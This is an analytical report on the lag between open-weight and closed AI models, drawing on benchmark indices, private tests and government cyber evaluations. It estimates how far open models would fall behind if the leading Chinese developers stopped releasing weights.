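# How far open-weight AI would fall behind if its leading developers stopped releasing models

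## What is being estimated, and who would be left

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, is available only through its developer's app or programming interface. The best open-weight models are somewhat behind the best closed ones. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026) put the gap at two to five months, according to the summary on AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* page. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from four Chinese developers: Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. If those four stopped releasing weights, other developers would continue from further behind, and the quantity to estimate is how much further behind they would be.

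A model can be open-weight without being open source. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for models whose developers also publish the training data and code. Many open-weight models also carry restrictive licences. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from inference services (companies that run the model for paying customers) above $20 million, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 requires a security review above $10 billion. Such terms affect who can build a business on a model, but the model still counts as open-weight because anyone can download it.

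The question became practical in the second half of 2026. In July, Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had been meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Relaying the report in *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*, Nusca (2026) wrote that the talks covered both closed and open models. Quartz (2026) added that there was no timeline and no certainty of any measure. In October, the ministry published draft export controls on AI. Developers have also taken their own precautions with open models. Moonshot AI cut hacking data before releasing the weights of its newest model, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Meta gave its latest open model extra safety training, which Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*,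 guessed had lowered its score on a public index by one point.

The October draft does not ban open releases. It adds 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of controlled exports and covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through APIs, websites or apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, which protects models that are already out. A new model's weights are not yet public, so their release would presumably depend on another provision, simplified licensing for open-source exports. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, took this to mean automatic approval and thought the alarm overblown, but noted that others saw a framework Beijing could use later. The outright prohibitions are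 narrower and include the core technologies of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Public consultation closed on 15 November.

Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (August 2026) argued that Beijing certainly has the means to stop releases but has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. The Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (October 2026) took much the same view of the draft.

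### Lag and capability gap

Estimating the gap requires two running records. The closed frontier on a given date is the best score any publicly available closed model has reached by then on a given benchmark or index. The open frontier is the same measure for open-weight models. Neither record includes models that developers keep for internal use.

The distance between the two frontiers can be stated in points or in time. The capability gap is the difference in score on one date. The lag is the time since the closed frontier first stood where the open frontier stands now:

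L(t) = t − T(O(t))

Here O(t) is the open frontier's score on date t, and T(x) is the date the closed frontier first reached score x. Lambert and Brand (2026) use essentially this measure in *Podcast #21*. When a new open model overtakes a closed one, they ask how long ago the closed model came out.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the closed frontier scores 100 points on 1 January of year 1, 110 on 1 July and 120 on 1 January of year 2. On that last date, a leading releaser publishes an open-weight model that scores 110. The capability gap is 10 points, and the lag is six months, because the closed frontier first reached 110 on 1 July of year 1. If the best open-weight model from anyone else scores 100, removing the leading releaser's model from the record moves the matching date back to 1 January of year 1. The removal estimate is this recalculated lag of twelve months.

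Unlike a deletion, a real stop would leave people with the weights they had already downloaded. If the leading releaser in the example stopped right after that release, the open frontier would stay at 110, and the lag would grow by one day every day until another developer passed that score. After that, the lag would depend on the relative pace, which is the open frontier's rate of improvement divided by the closed frontier's. If the remaining developers also gain 10 points every six months, they reach 110 on 1 July of year 2 and 120 six months later, twelve months behind each time, as the removal estimate implied. If they gain only 5 points every six months, they reach 110 eighteen months late and 120 twenty-four months late. If both frontiers rise linearly, a relative pace of r adds 1 − r years of lag per year. A removal estimate is therefore a starting point, and it holds as a forecast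 only if the remaining developers improve as fast as the closed frontier.

Points also change meaning when an index changes. On 23 October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot AI's new model scored 55 on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, compared with 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for the next-best closed models. By early December, Lambert and Brand placed the same Moonshot model in the low 40s on a new version of the index. A lag in months can at least be compared across versions and indices.

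However, this measure is coarse, because a small difference in score can shift the lag by the whole interval between two closed releases. In October, only Opus 5.5 scored above Moonshot's 55 points, so the formula would date the lag from Opus 5.5's release. If Moonshot had scored 53, the formula would have used the earlier release date of the first closed model to reach 53.

Open models also have to be dated consistently, which means using the day the weights appear. Dates for the same model can differ by about two weeks, a noticeable part of a lag of only a few months. Moonshot AI put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October and published the weights about two weeks later. For GLM-5.3, Lambert gives a release date of 18 August, while Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a catalogue of open-weight models, lists it under 4 September.

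### The leading releasers

As of early December 2026, the strongest open-weight model is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 104 billion at a time, and its weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that it is the July model, Kimi K3, with much more training.

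Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has the open-weight model GLM-5.3. TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) reports that Z.ai made its successor, GLM-5.4, available through its Coding Plan subscription in November. A subscription launch does not advance the open-weight frontier, and Amazon was still using GLM-5.3 as Z.ai's entry in a comparison of open-weight models on 1 December.

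DeepSeek is moving to a new family of models. In September it introduced the smallest, V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters. DeepSeek (2026) reported that V4.1-Flash beat the older flagship, V4-Pro, and the company began sending V4-Pro's API traffic to the new model until a V4.1-Pro is ready. In October it released updated V4.1-Flash weights under the permissive MIT licence. Alibaba's current line is Qwen 3.8. Its 27-billion-parameter version, small enough for modest hardware, received more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary.

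These four do not always hold the top place. Brand and Lambert noted that the highest-ranked open model on Artificial Analysis on 20 October was MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi. If the four had stopped releasing models that day, the top open score on that index would not have changed.

### The developers likely to remain

The field outside China changed a lot in about ten weeks. Before October, by Lambert's count, Chinese companies had released more than 20 open-weight models better than the best Western one. Then Meta released Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that Lambert placed near DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. The same month, the start-up Reflection AI released its first model, Beam, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Thinking Machines, another American start-up, followed on 5 November with Inkling 2 Small, which is roughly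 level with GLM-5.3.

Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, is the strongest of the group. Lambert and Brand put it at about 38 on the newest Artificial Analysis index, with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro in the low 40s and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 perhaps in the low 30s. If those recollected figures are right, one American model is already ahead of Z.ai's best open release. How close Ergo is to Kimi K3.1 Pro depends on the test. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo scored 74.2 to Kimi's 77.9 on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, and 21.3 to Kimi's 35.7 on Terminal-Bench Science. Ergo leads 65.4 to 58.6 on Amazon's own unpublished tasks, but outsiders are least able to check that comparison.

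It is uncertain whether Amazon will keep releasing models. It shut its AGI laboratory in July, and Ergo surprised people who follow the field closely. Ergo also has a revenue-sharing licence, and Lambert and Brand consider it an open question whether such licences earn enough to sustain releases of this kind.

Several other developers have longer records or different aims. The French company Mistral announced Mistral Large 4 in October without weights, but by December Amazon was listing it among open-weight models. Nvidia, the chipmaker, announced Nemotron 4 Super on 1 December and usually publishes most of its training data as well. OpenAI's gpt-oss dates from August 2025. Google has Gemma 4, and the American non-profit Ai2 has Olmo 3, which comes with its data and code. These last three are not in Amazon's comparison of leading models, and would probably matter more as a base for other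 people's research than as the leading open models. The research group IFM also belongs on the list. According to Interconnects, its K2-Horizon scored 37.8 on the Artificial Analysis index in September, when GLM-5.3 scored 48.6.

### Three ways of stopping

In scenario A, the four leading developers stop releasing open models and everyone else continues, including Xiaomi and other Chinese developers such as MiniMax and Inclusion AI. This is the mildest case because one of the remaining companies held the top place in October. In scenario B, all Chinese developers stop, as they might under a government order, and the best new open models come from American and European developers and a few others.

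In Scenario C, every developer, wherever it is based, stops releasing models above some capability level but goes on releasing weaker ones. The open frontier advances as before until it reaches that level, then stays there. From then on, the lag is the time since the closed frontier passed the same level. In the made-up example, a ceiling of 120 points would mean a lag of two years on 1 January of year 4 and three years on 1 January of year 5. The talent and computing power of the remaining developers would not affect this lag.

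| Developers | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba | stop | stop | stop above the level |
| Xiaomi, MiniMax, Inclusion AI, other Chinese developers | continue | stop | stop above the level |
| Meta, Amazon, Reflection AI, Thinking Machines, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, Ai2, IFM | continue | continue | stop above the level |

Each scenario has a weaker and a stronger version, because a developer can stop publishing weights and still publish papers. Xiaomi released a detailed technical report with MiMo-V2.6-Pro, along with some of the environments it used for training, and DeepSeek published a paper with V4.1-Flash. If such reports continued, the remaining developers could copy the methods and would lose only the finished models. Even that loss can be serious. Brand and Lambert point out that Nvidia has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's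 models to train its Nemotron models, so if DeepSeek stopped releasing models, it could slow a developer that the table lists as continuing.

If the leading developers also stopped publishing papers, the remaining developers would have to rediscover the methods or hire people who know them. They might still be able to use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. API access to the stronger model is enough for this. China's October draft does not restrict API access, so a halt to weight releases under similar rules would not by itself cut off those outputs.

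## How far behind open models are on public indices

Any estimate of the lag after a stop has to start from the lag while the leading developers are still releasing models. On public indices, which combine results from many benchmarks into one score, most estimates for 2026 fall between two and six months. The estimates use different indices and different methods. Analysts disagree about how close an open model must come to count as having caught up, and some measure the lag only on release days while others measure it every day.

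### Epoch AI's daily comparison

The most carefully documented estimate is Edwards and Emberson's May 2026 study for the research group Epoch AI, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for a model's general ability. Developers and testers run different models on different benchmarks, so the method behind the ECI, set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), makes models comparable by estimating every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale. The inputs Epoch AI lists include outside leaderboards, such as Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench 2.0, and developers' self-reported scores on several older benchmarks. On the ECI scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150.

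Edwards and Emberson calculated a lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, then averaged the lags. For each day, they took the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far and found the most recent date on which the best model at the time was not significantly better than that open model. The lag was the time since that date.

They defined "significantly better" using a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. They drew benchmark scores at random from the full set, with replacement, so some scores came up several times and others not at all. They refitted the index to each sample, which gave every model a slightly different ECI each time. They counted an open model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it had the higher ECI in at least 5% of the samples.

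Open models lagged closed models by an average of four months, and the average capability gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The lag grew to six months when the open model's point estimate had to be higher than the closed model's.

The 5% rule is generous to open models. An open model that loses to a closed one in 94% of the samples has still caught up. The rule also makes the lag depend on how precisely the index measures each model, since a model with few test results has a more uncertain score and can reach 5% more easily. Some of the scores that Epoch AI published with the study show how much can depend on this:

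| Model | Access | Released | ECI | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 150.8–161.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | closed | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 150.2–162.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | closed | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 153.1–164.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 23 April 2026 | 158.2 | 155.4–165.8 |

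By point estimates, Kimi K2.6 had passed GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, so it was five months behind at release. Its uncertainty range overlaps heavily with those of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. If it beat both in at least 5% of the samples, the matching date would move to early February, when stronger closed models came out, and the lag would fall to about two and a half months. The overlap alone does not show whether it did, because Edwards and Emberson compared models in pairs within each sample, which cancels errors that affect both models.

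The lag formula L(t) compares the scores themselves, so the six-month figure corresponds to it. The four-month figure is better read as how long the closed frontier has been clearly ahead.

### Why 8 points is not four months

The two headline results at first seem hard to reconcile. Epoch AI compares an 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from one to the other, more than twice the reported lag.

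The 5% rule explains about two months of this, because it shortens the lag but doesn't affect the capability gap, which is the difference between two scores. Much of the rest arises because the closed frontier moves in jumps. Gemini 3 Pro raised it from 150.2 to 153.5, almost two points above the score Kimi K2.6 later reached. Kimi K2.6's lag counts from the day of that jump, so it covers only the time the closed frontier took to add the rest of the capability gap.

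The time the closed frontier takes to gain a point also changes. The best closed score rose by about 9 points between GPT-5's release and late April 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 169 by 23 October (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and a chart by Globaia puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November. The best score therefore rose by about 15 points in roughly seven months, twice the earlier pace. At the later pace, the closed frontier would gain 8 points in under four months.

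Scores from different editions of the index should be compared with care, because Epoch AI refits it as results come in. In October 2025, Epoch AI likened a gap of about 7 points to the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. Those two models were about 6 points apart in its scores at the time, but less than 3 points apart in its May 2026 scores. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported a five-point gap for 1 September, but because of the refitting, this is not good evidence that open models had gained three points since May.

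### Whether the lag has grown

Four months is slightly longer than Epoch AI's previous estimate of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3). That estimate comes from Emberson's October 2025 study, *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average*, which covered January 2023 to October 2025 and also estimated a capability gap of 7 points (interval 0 to 14).

Emberson averaged the lag over score levels instead of days, measuring how much later open models reached each ECI level that both kinds of model had reached. A level that open models reached quickly counts as much in this average as one where they were stuck for a year. Because of this difference in method, and because the later figure lies well inside the earlier interval, the two studies give little reason to think that the lag had really grown.

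The earlier study is more useful for showing how the gap varied around its average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, and only under a lenient rule that counted its score of 125 as matching GPT-4's 126. A few months later there was no measurable gap. Epoch AI rated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and closed models regained the lead only when OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

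### Lag at release and lag today

The most recent overall figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026). Raschka measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or exceeded an open model's score to the day the open model's weights became public. This is the formula L(t) applied on release days.

Raschka used Artificial Analysis' Progress Index because he needed an index that stays comparable over several years. The company's better-known Intelligence Index changes its tests between versions, and version 5 re-scored only the newest models, according to Globaia. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an item response theory estimate across the company's evaluations. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates ability and test difficulty together, much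 as the ECI does.

By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 and was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. It was still the best open model on 3 December, when it was 93 days behind. Raschka's separate figure for the best American open model is about twice as long.

Kimi K3.1 Pro had not changed in those 29 days. The lag had grown by one day every day, as it would if the leading developers stopped releasing open models. It falls only when a better open model comes out. New closed models do not affect the lag, but they do widen the capability gap, which stood at 31 points on the Progress Index on 3 December (368 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro).

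The lag therefore grows by one day each day until the next open record, then drops. If an open model is ℓ days behind at release and the next open record comes g days later, the average lag in between is ℓ + g/2. Lags measured at release are the low points, so an average over all days, like Epoch AI's, will be higher even if both use the same index and rule. The lag also depends on the choice of release date. Counting from Kimi K3.1 Pro's API launch would have given 52 days instead of 64.

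Raschka's other release-day lags show no steady trend:

| Open-weight model | Released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |

Single entries in such a list depend heavily on the index, even when the dating method is the same. A 130-day lag for DeepSeek-R1 corresponds to OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024. On the ECI, however, DeepSeek-R1 scores 139.9 and o1-preview 136.0. The first closed model to reach DeepSeek-R1's level on that index was the full version of o1, which gives a lag of 46 days.

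*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) provides a larger set of release-day lags, from an analysis of 324 open models on version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index. By 17 June 2026, 23 of them had set a new open record. Their lags ranged from 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3. The record-holder on that date, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, had come out 3.4 months after its closed equivalent.

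### Why the trends are hard to extend

Some measurements suggest that open models are improving faster than closed ones. For example, Mozilla fitted trends to data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla estimated that open models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length that open models could manage was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models.

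Closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, which is 0.8 of a doubling (log₂ 1.74 ≈ 0.80). At one doubling every 5.5 months, that lead amounts to about 4.4 months (0.80 × 5.5).

If both rates held, which they may not, open models would improve 5.5/3.9 ≈ 1.4 times as fast as closed ones, gaining 1/3.9 − 1/5.5 ≈ 0.075 doublings a month. They would close the 0.8-doubling gap in just under eleven months, in 2027, and then move ahead.

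Extended backwards, the same rates imply that closed models were 2.6 doublings ahead two years before Mozilla's September 2026 edition, a lag of about 14 months. But in late summer 2024, Epoch AI's index had Llama 3.1 405B level with the best closed model. The two measures are different, but a trend that is wrong about the recent past by more than a year is a poor guide to the future. Mozilla also has little data on the most capable models. It calls its calculation a "simplified reproduction", and the longest task length it gives for a closed model, about 12 hours, is for Claude Opus 4.6, which was already seven months old.

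Growth rates have also changed before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI score to April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's task lengths to October 2024. Even if the 3.9-month doubling time for open models were exact, it would include the leading developers' models, so it could not be applied to the developers who would remain if those leaders stopped releasing theirs.

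This kind of extrapolation has already had one clear test. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extrapolated the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index to zero around 3 December. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. Dborin did not believe the forecast and had repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, where the average lag was flat at just under five months. Much of the apparent catching up came from the coding index, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag had grown moderately.

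Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) explain the unstable trend differently in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and argue that the gap reopens at the start of each, when a closed developer finds something new, and closes as other developers work out how it was done. They ran their own selection of benchmarks for each era. In the reasoning era, open models took 8.5 months to match the first closed model, o1-preview. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. By their count, the catch-up time has halved with each era.

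This pattern rests on only three eras, and it measures how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era, not the latest. In the agent era, OpenAI and Anthropic released a new model every 51 days on average, so they had released several more by the time an open model matched the first. If the account is right, fast growth in open models may simply be typical of the second half of a cycle, and it would end when a closed developer introduces the next new technique.

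The lag in one field can also be much longer than the overall figure. In October, the best open model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity version of the ECI was GLM-5.3, with 160 points. According to Mantell and Stewart, this put it between GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April, so it was six to seven months behind. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had both reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, but the result is a reason not to apply a general lag of three or four months to hacking ability.

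### What the indices miss

Epoch AI expects its own figures to understate the gap, for two reasons. The first is that developers can tune their models to public benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues describe developers building many training environments that closely imitate a benchmark's tasks, which raises a model's score faster than its usefulness elsewhere. Closed developers can do this too, so it distorts the lag only if open developers do more of it. Epoch AI thinks that is plausible, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Similarly, Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's combined benchmark, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable 5 for daily use, partly because of the products Anthropic has built around it.

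The second reason is that some closed models never receive a score. Epoch AI can calculate an ECI only for models with enough public results, and developers sometimes hold back their strongest systems for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, for example, appears in the May 2026 data as an unreleased system without a score. Even released models may have existed for months beforehand. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They assume that training of Anthropic's Mythos ended in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Fable 5. A lag counted from public releases omits this wait, so it understates how long ago a closed developer first had the capability.

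Missing scores can also make open models look worse than they are. DeepSeek V4 Pro had been out for a month when Epoch AI published its May study, but it had no ECI score. On the Intelligence Index, it scored higher at release than any earlier open model and had the shortest lag on record.

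## Longer lags on private benchmarks and government tests

Open models lag further behind on tests whose questions are not public. Most 2026 estimates of the lag from public indices fall between two and six months, while most from private benchmarks and government tests fall between four and ten.

Private tests may give a more accurate baseline because developers cannot easily tune a model to them, and the questions are less likely to end up in its training data. However, they can also overstate the lag. Testers usually have to send their questions to the developer's servers to test a closed model, but can run an open-weight model on their own machines, so any questions that leak this way help closed models.

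### Public and private benchmarks compared

A 2026 analysis compared 9 public benchmarks with 8 private ones. The public benchmarks include GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam. The private ones include FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

The analysts set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, DeepSeek-R1 crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview, the first closed model to cross them, so the analysts recorded a gap of 4.3 months and dated it to DeepSeek-R1's release. If the same two models set the gap at several thresholds on one benchmark, the analysts counted it once. They then drew smoothed trends through the resulting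 gaps, of which there were about 110.

Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones, where the lag was close to the four months Epoch AI found on its general index. In both groups, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 came out, and has grown since. The groups have no benchmarks in common, so the analysts took this agreement as a sign that the trend is real.

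A gap measured this way is usually longer than the lag on the day a model comes out. Suppose closed models first reach 30% on a benchmark in January, 35% in April and 40% in July, and an open model jumps from below 30% to exactly 40% in December. The formula L(t) gives a lag of five months. The threshold method gives gaps of eleven, eight and five months, an average of eight, because it also counts the time the lower scores went unmatched. This affects public and private benchmarks alike, so it does not explain the difference between them, but it makes 8 to 10 months a high estimate of how far behind a new open model is at release.

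Several other problems could inflate the gap, some of them mainly on private benchmarks:

- Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data. Faulty hosting can lower a model's score in ways that are hard to detect.
- The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run, an effect known as the winner's curse. Benchmarks usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to be lucky.
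- Some private benchmarks are only partly private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, and testers have sent ARC-AGI questions to closed developers through their APIs.

Few benchmarks test every important model, so choosing the data also meant judging, for each threshold, whether a missing model would probably have crossed it first. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements. The analysts overruled it in several cases, each time to accept a gap it had rejected. The three reasoning benchmarks had the longest gaps and were all private, so some of the difference between public and private tests may be a difference between reasoning and other skills.

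The analysts suspected that the lag is even longer in real work, because developers also train on the kinds of task that private benchmarks contain. Epoch AI found a little evidence for this when it gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart report that open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, where closed models did best. With one attempt per task, the test was too small to estimate the lag in months.

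The evidence that the gap has grown is weaker than the evidence that it differs between public and private tests. In the release-day data from *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the lag peaked with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and has narrowed since. That peak came about a month before the low point in the threshold analysis. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built by training V3 to reason, was released in between, so part of the conflict depends on which of the two models is used to measure the lag that winter. The two analyses also disagree about the period since then, which is harder to explain, so it is safer to estimate the starting lag without assuming that the gap is growing or shrinking.

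### CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, avoids the hosting problem by running open-weight models on its own cloud servers. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results using item response theory, the method behind the Progress Index. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

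pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI gave each domain equal weight and converted the abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, released the day before V4 Pro, scored 1260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro multiplies its odds of success by about 14, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

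Some of the individual scores show where the distance comes from:

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
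| PortBench (software) | private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

V4 Pro was 16 or 17 points behind Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which CAISI built itself, and on ARC-AGI-2. On the first three public benchmarks it was at most 5 points behind, and it was ahead in mathematics. Private tests may show a longer lag partly because they are newer and harder, and not only because they are secret. The mathematics and science tests have become too easy to separate strong models, and V4 Pro also did badly on the cybersecurity benchmark, which is public but hard.

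In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to make the model look weak.

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cyber ability, it was similar to Opus 4.6, which came out about four months before GLM-5.2.

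The fall from eight months to six is not clear evidence that open models were catching up. CAISI left ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weak points, out of the later assessment. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and V4 Pro scored 43.8%, a difference within the margins of error, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

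Open models also need to be set up carefully. To check for errors, CAISI reproduced both developers' published results on GPQA Diamond. It ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with a prompt from Z.ai. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt, so a tester who did not know about it would have found a longer lag.

CAISI's trend lines compare American models with Chinese ones, whereas the lag defined here compares closed models with open ones. The two comparisons produce much the same result as long as the best Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed. The results would diverge if Chinese developers kept improving their models but stopped releasing the weights.

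### Cyber tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. In internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

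The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill. The easiest are for people with some technical background, and only 8 are for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

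The higher figure comes from a simulated corporate network in which a model has to complete a 32-step attack on its own. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, released a little under seven months earlier. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for hacking. AISI trusts this test less than the short tasks because there are fewer simulated networks than short tasks. A model can also stall because it cannot keep to a long plan, even if it has the hacking skills.

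AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also gave every model the same number of tokens, the units of text that models process, although tokens cost much less with open models. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so a user could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. The lag might therefore be shorter for someone on a fixed budget.

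A short lag can still mean a large capability gap. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and found that it reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. The institutes did not give the lag in months, but only three months had passed since the April jump.

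Open models have since reached a similar level. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports results from three new simulated networks with stronger security. Claude Mythos 5 dates from June, about five months before Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. AISI concluded that the lag had stayed broadly the same since its July estimate.

Epoch AI's cyber index appears to show a longer lag. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models. CAISI had also tested GLM-5.3 and found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

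Much of the difference from AISI's figure comes from the dates used. The six to seven months are counted to mid-October, some weeks after GLM-5.3's release. GPT-5.5, the first publicly available closed model to pass GLM-5.3's score, came out on 23 April, which was 117 days before GLM-5.3's release if that was on 18 August, or 134 days if it was on 4 September. GLM-5.3 was about four months behind at release, at the short end of AISI's range.

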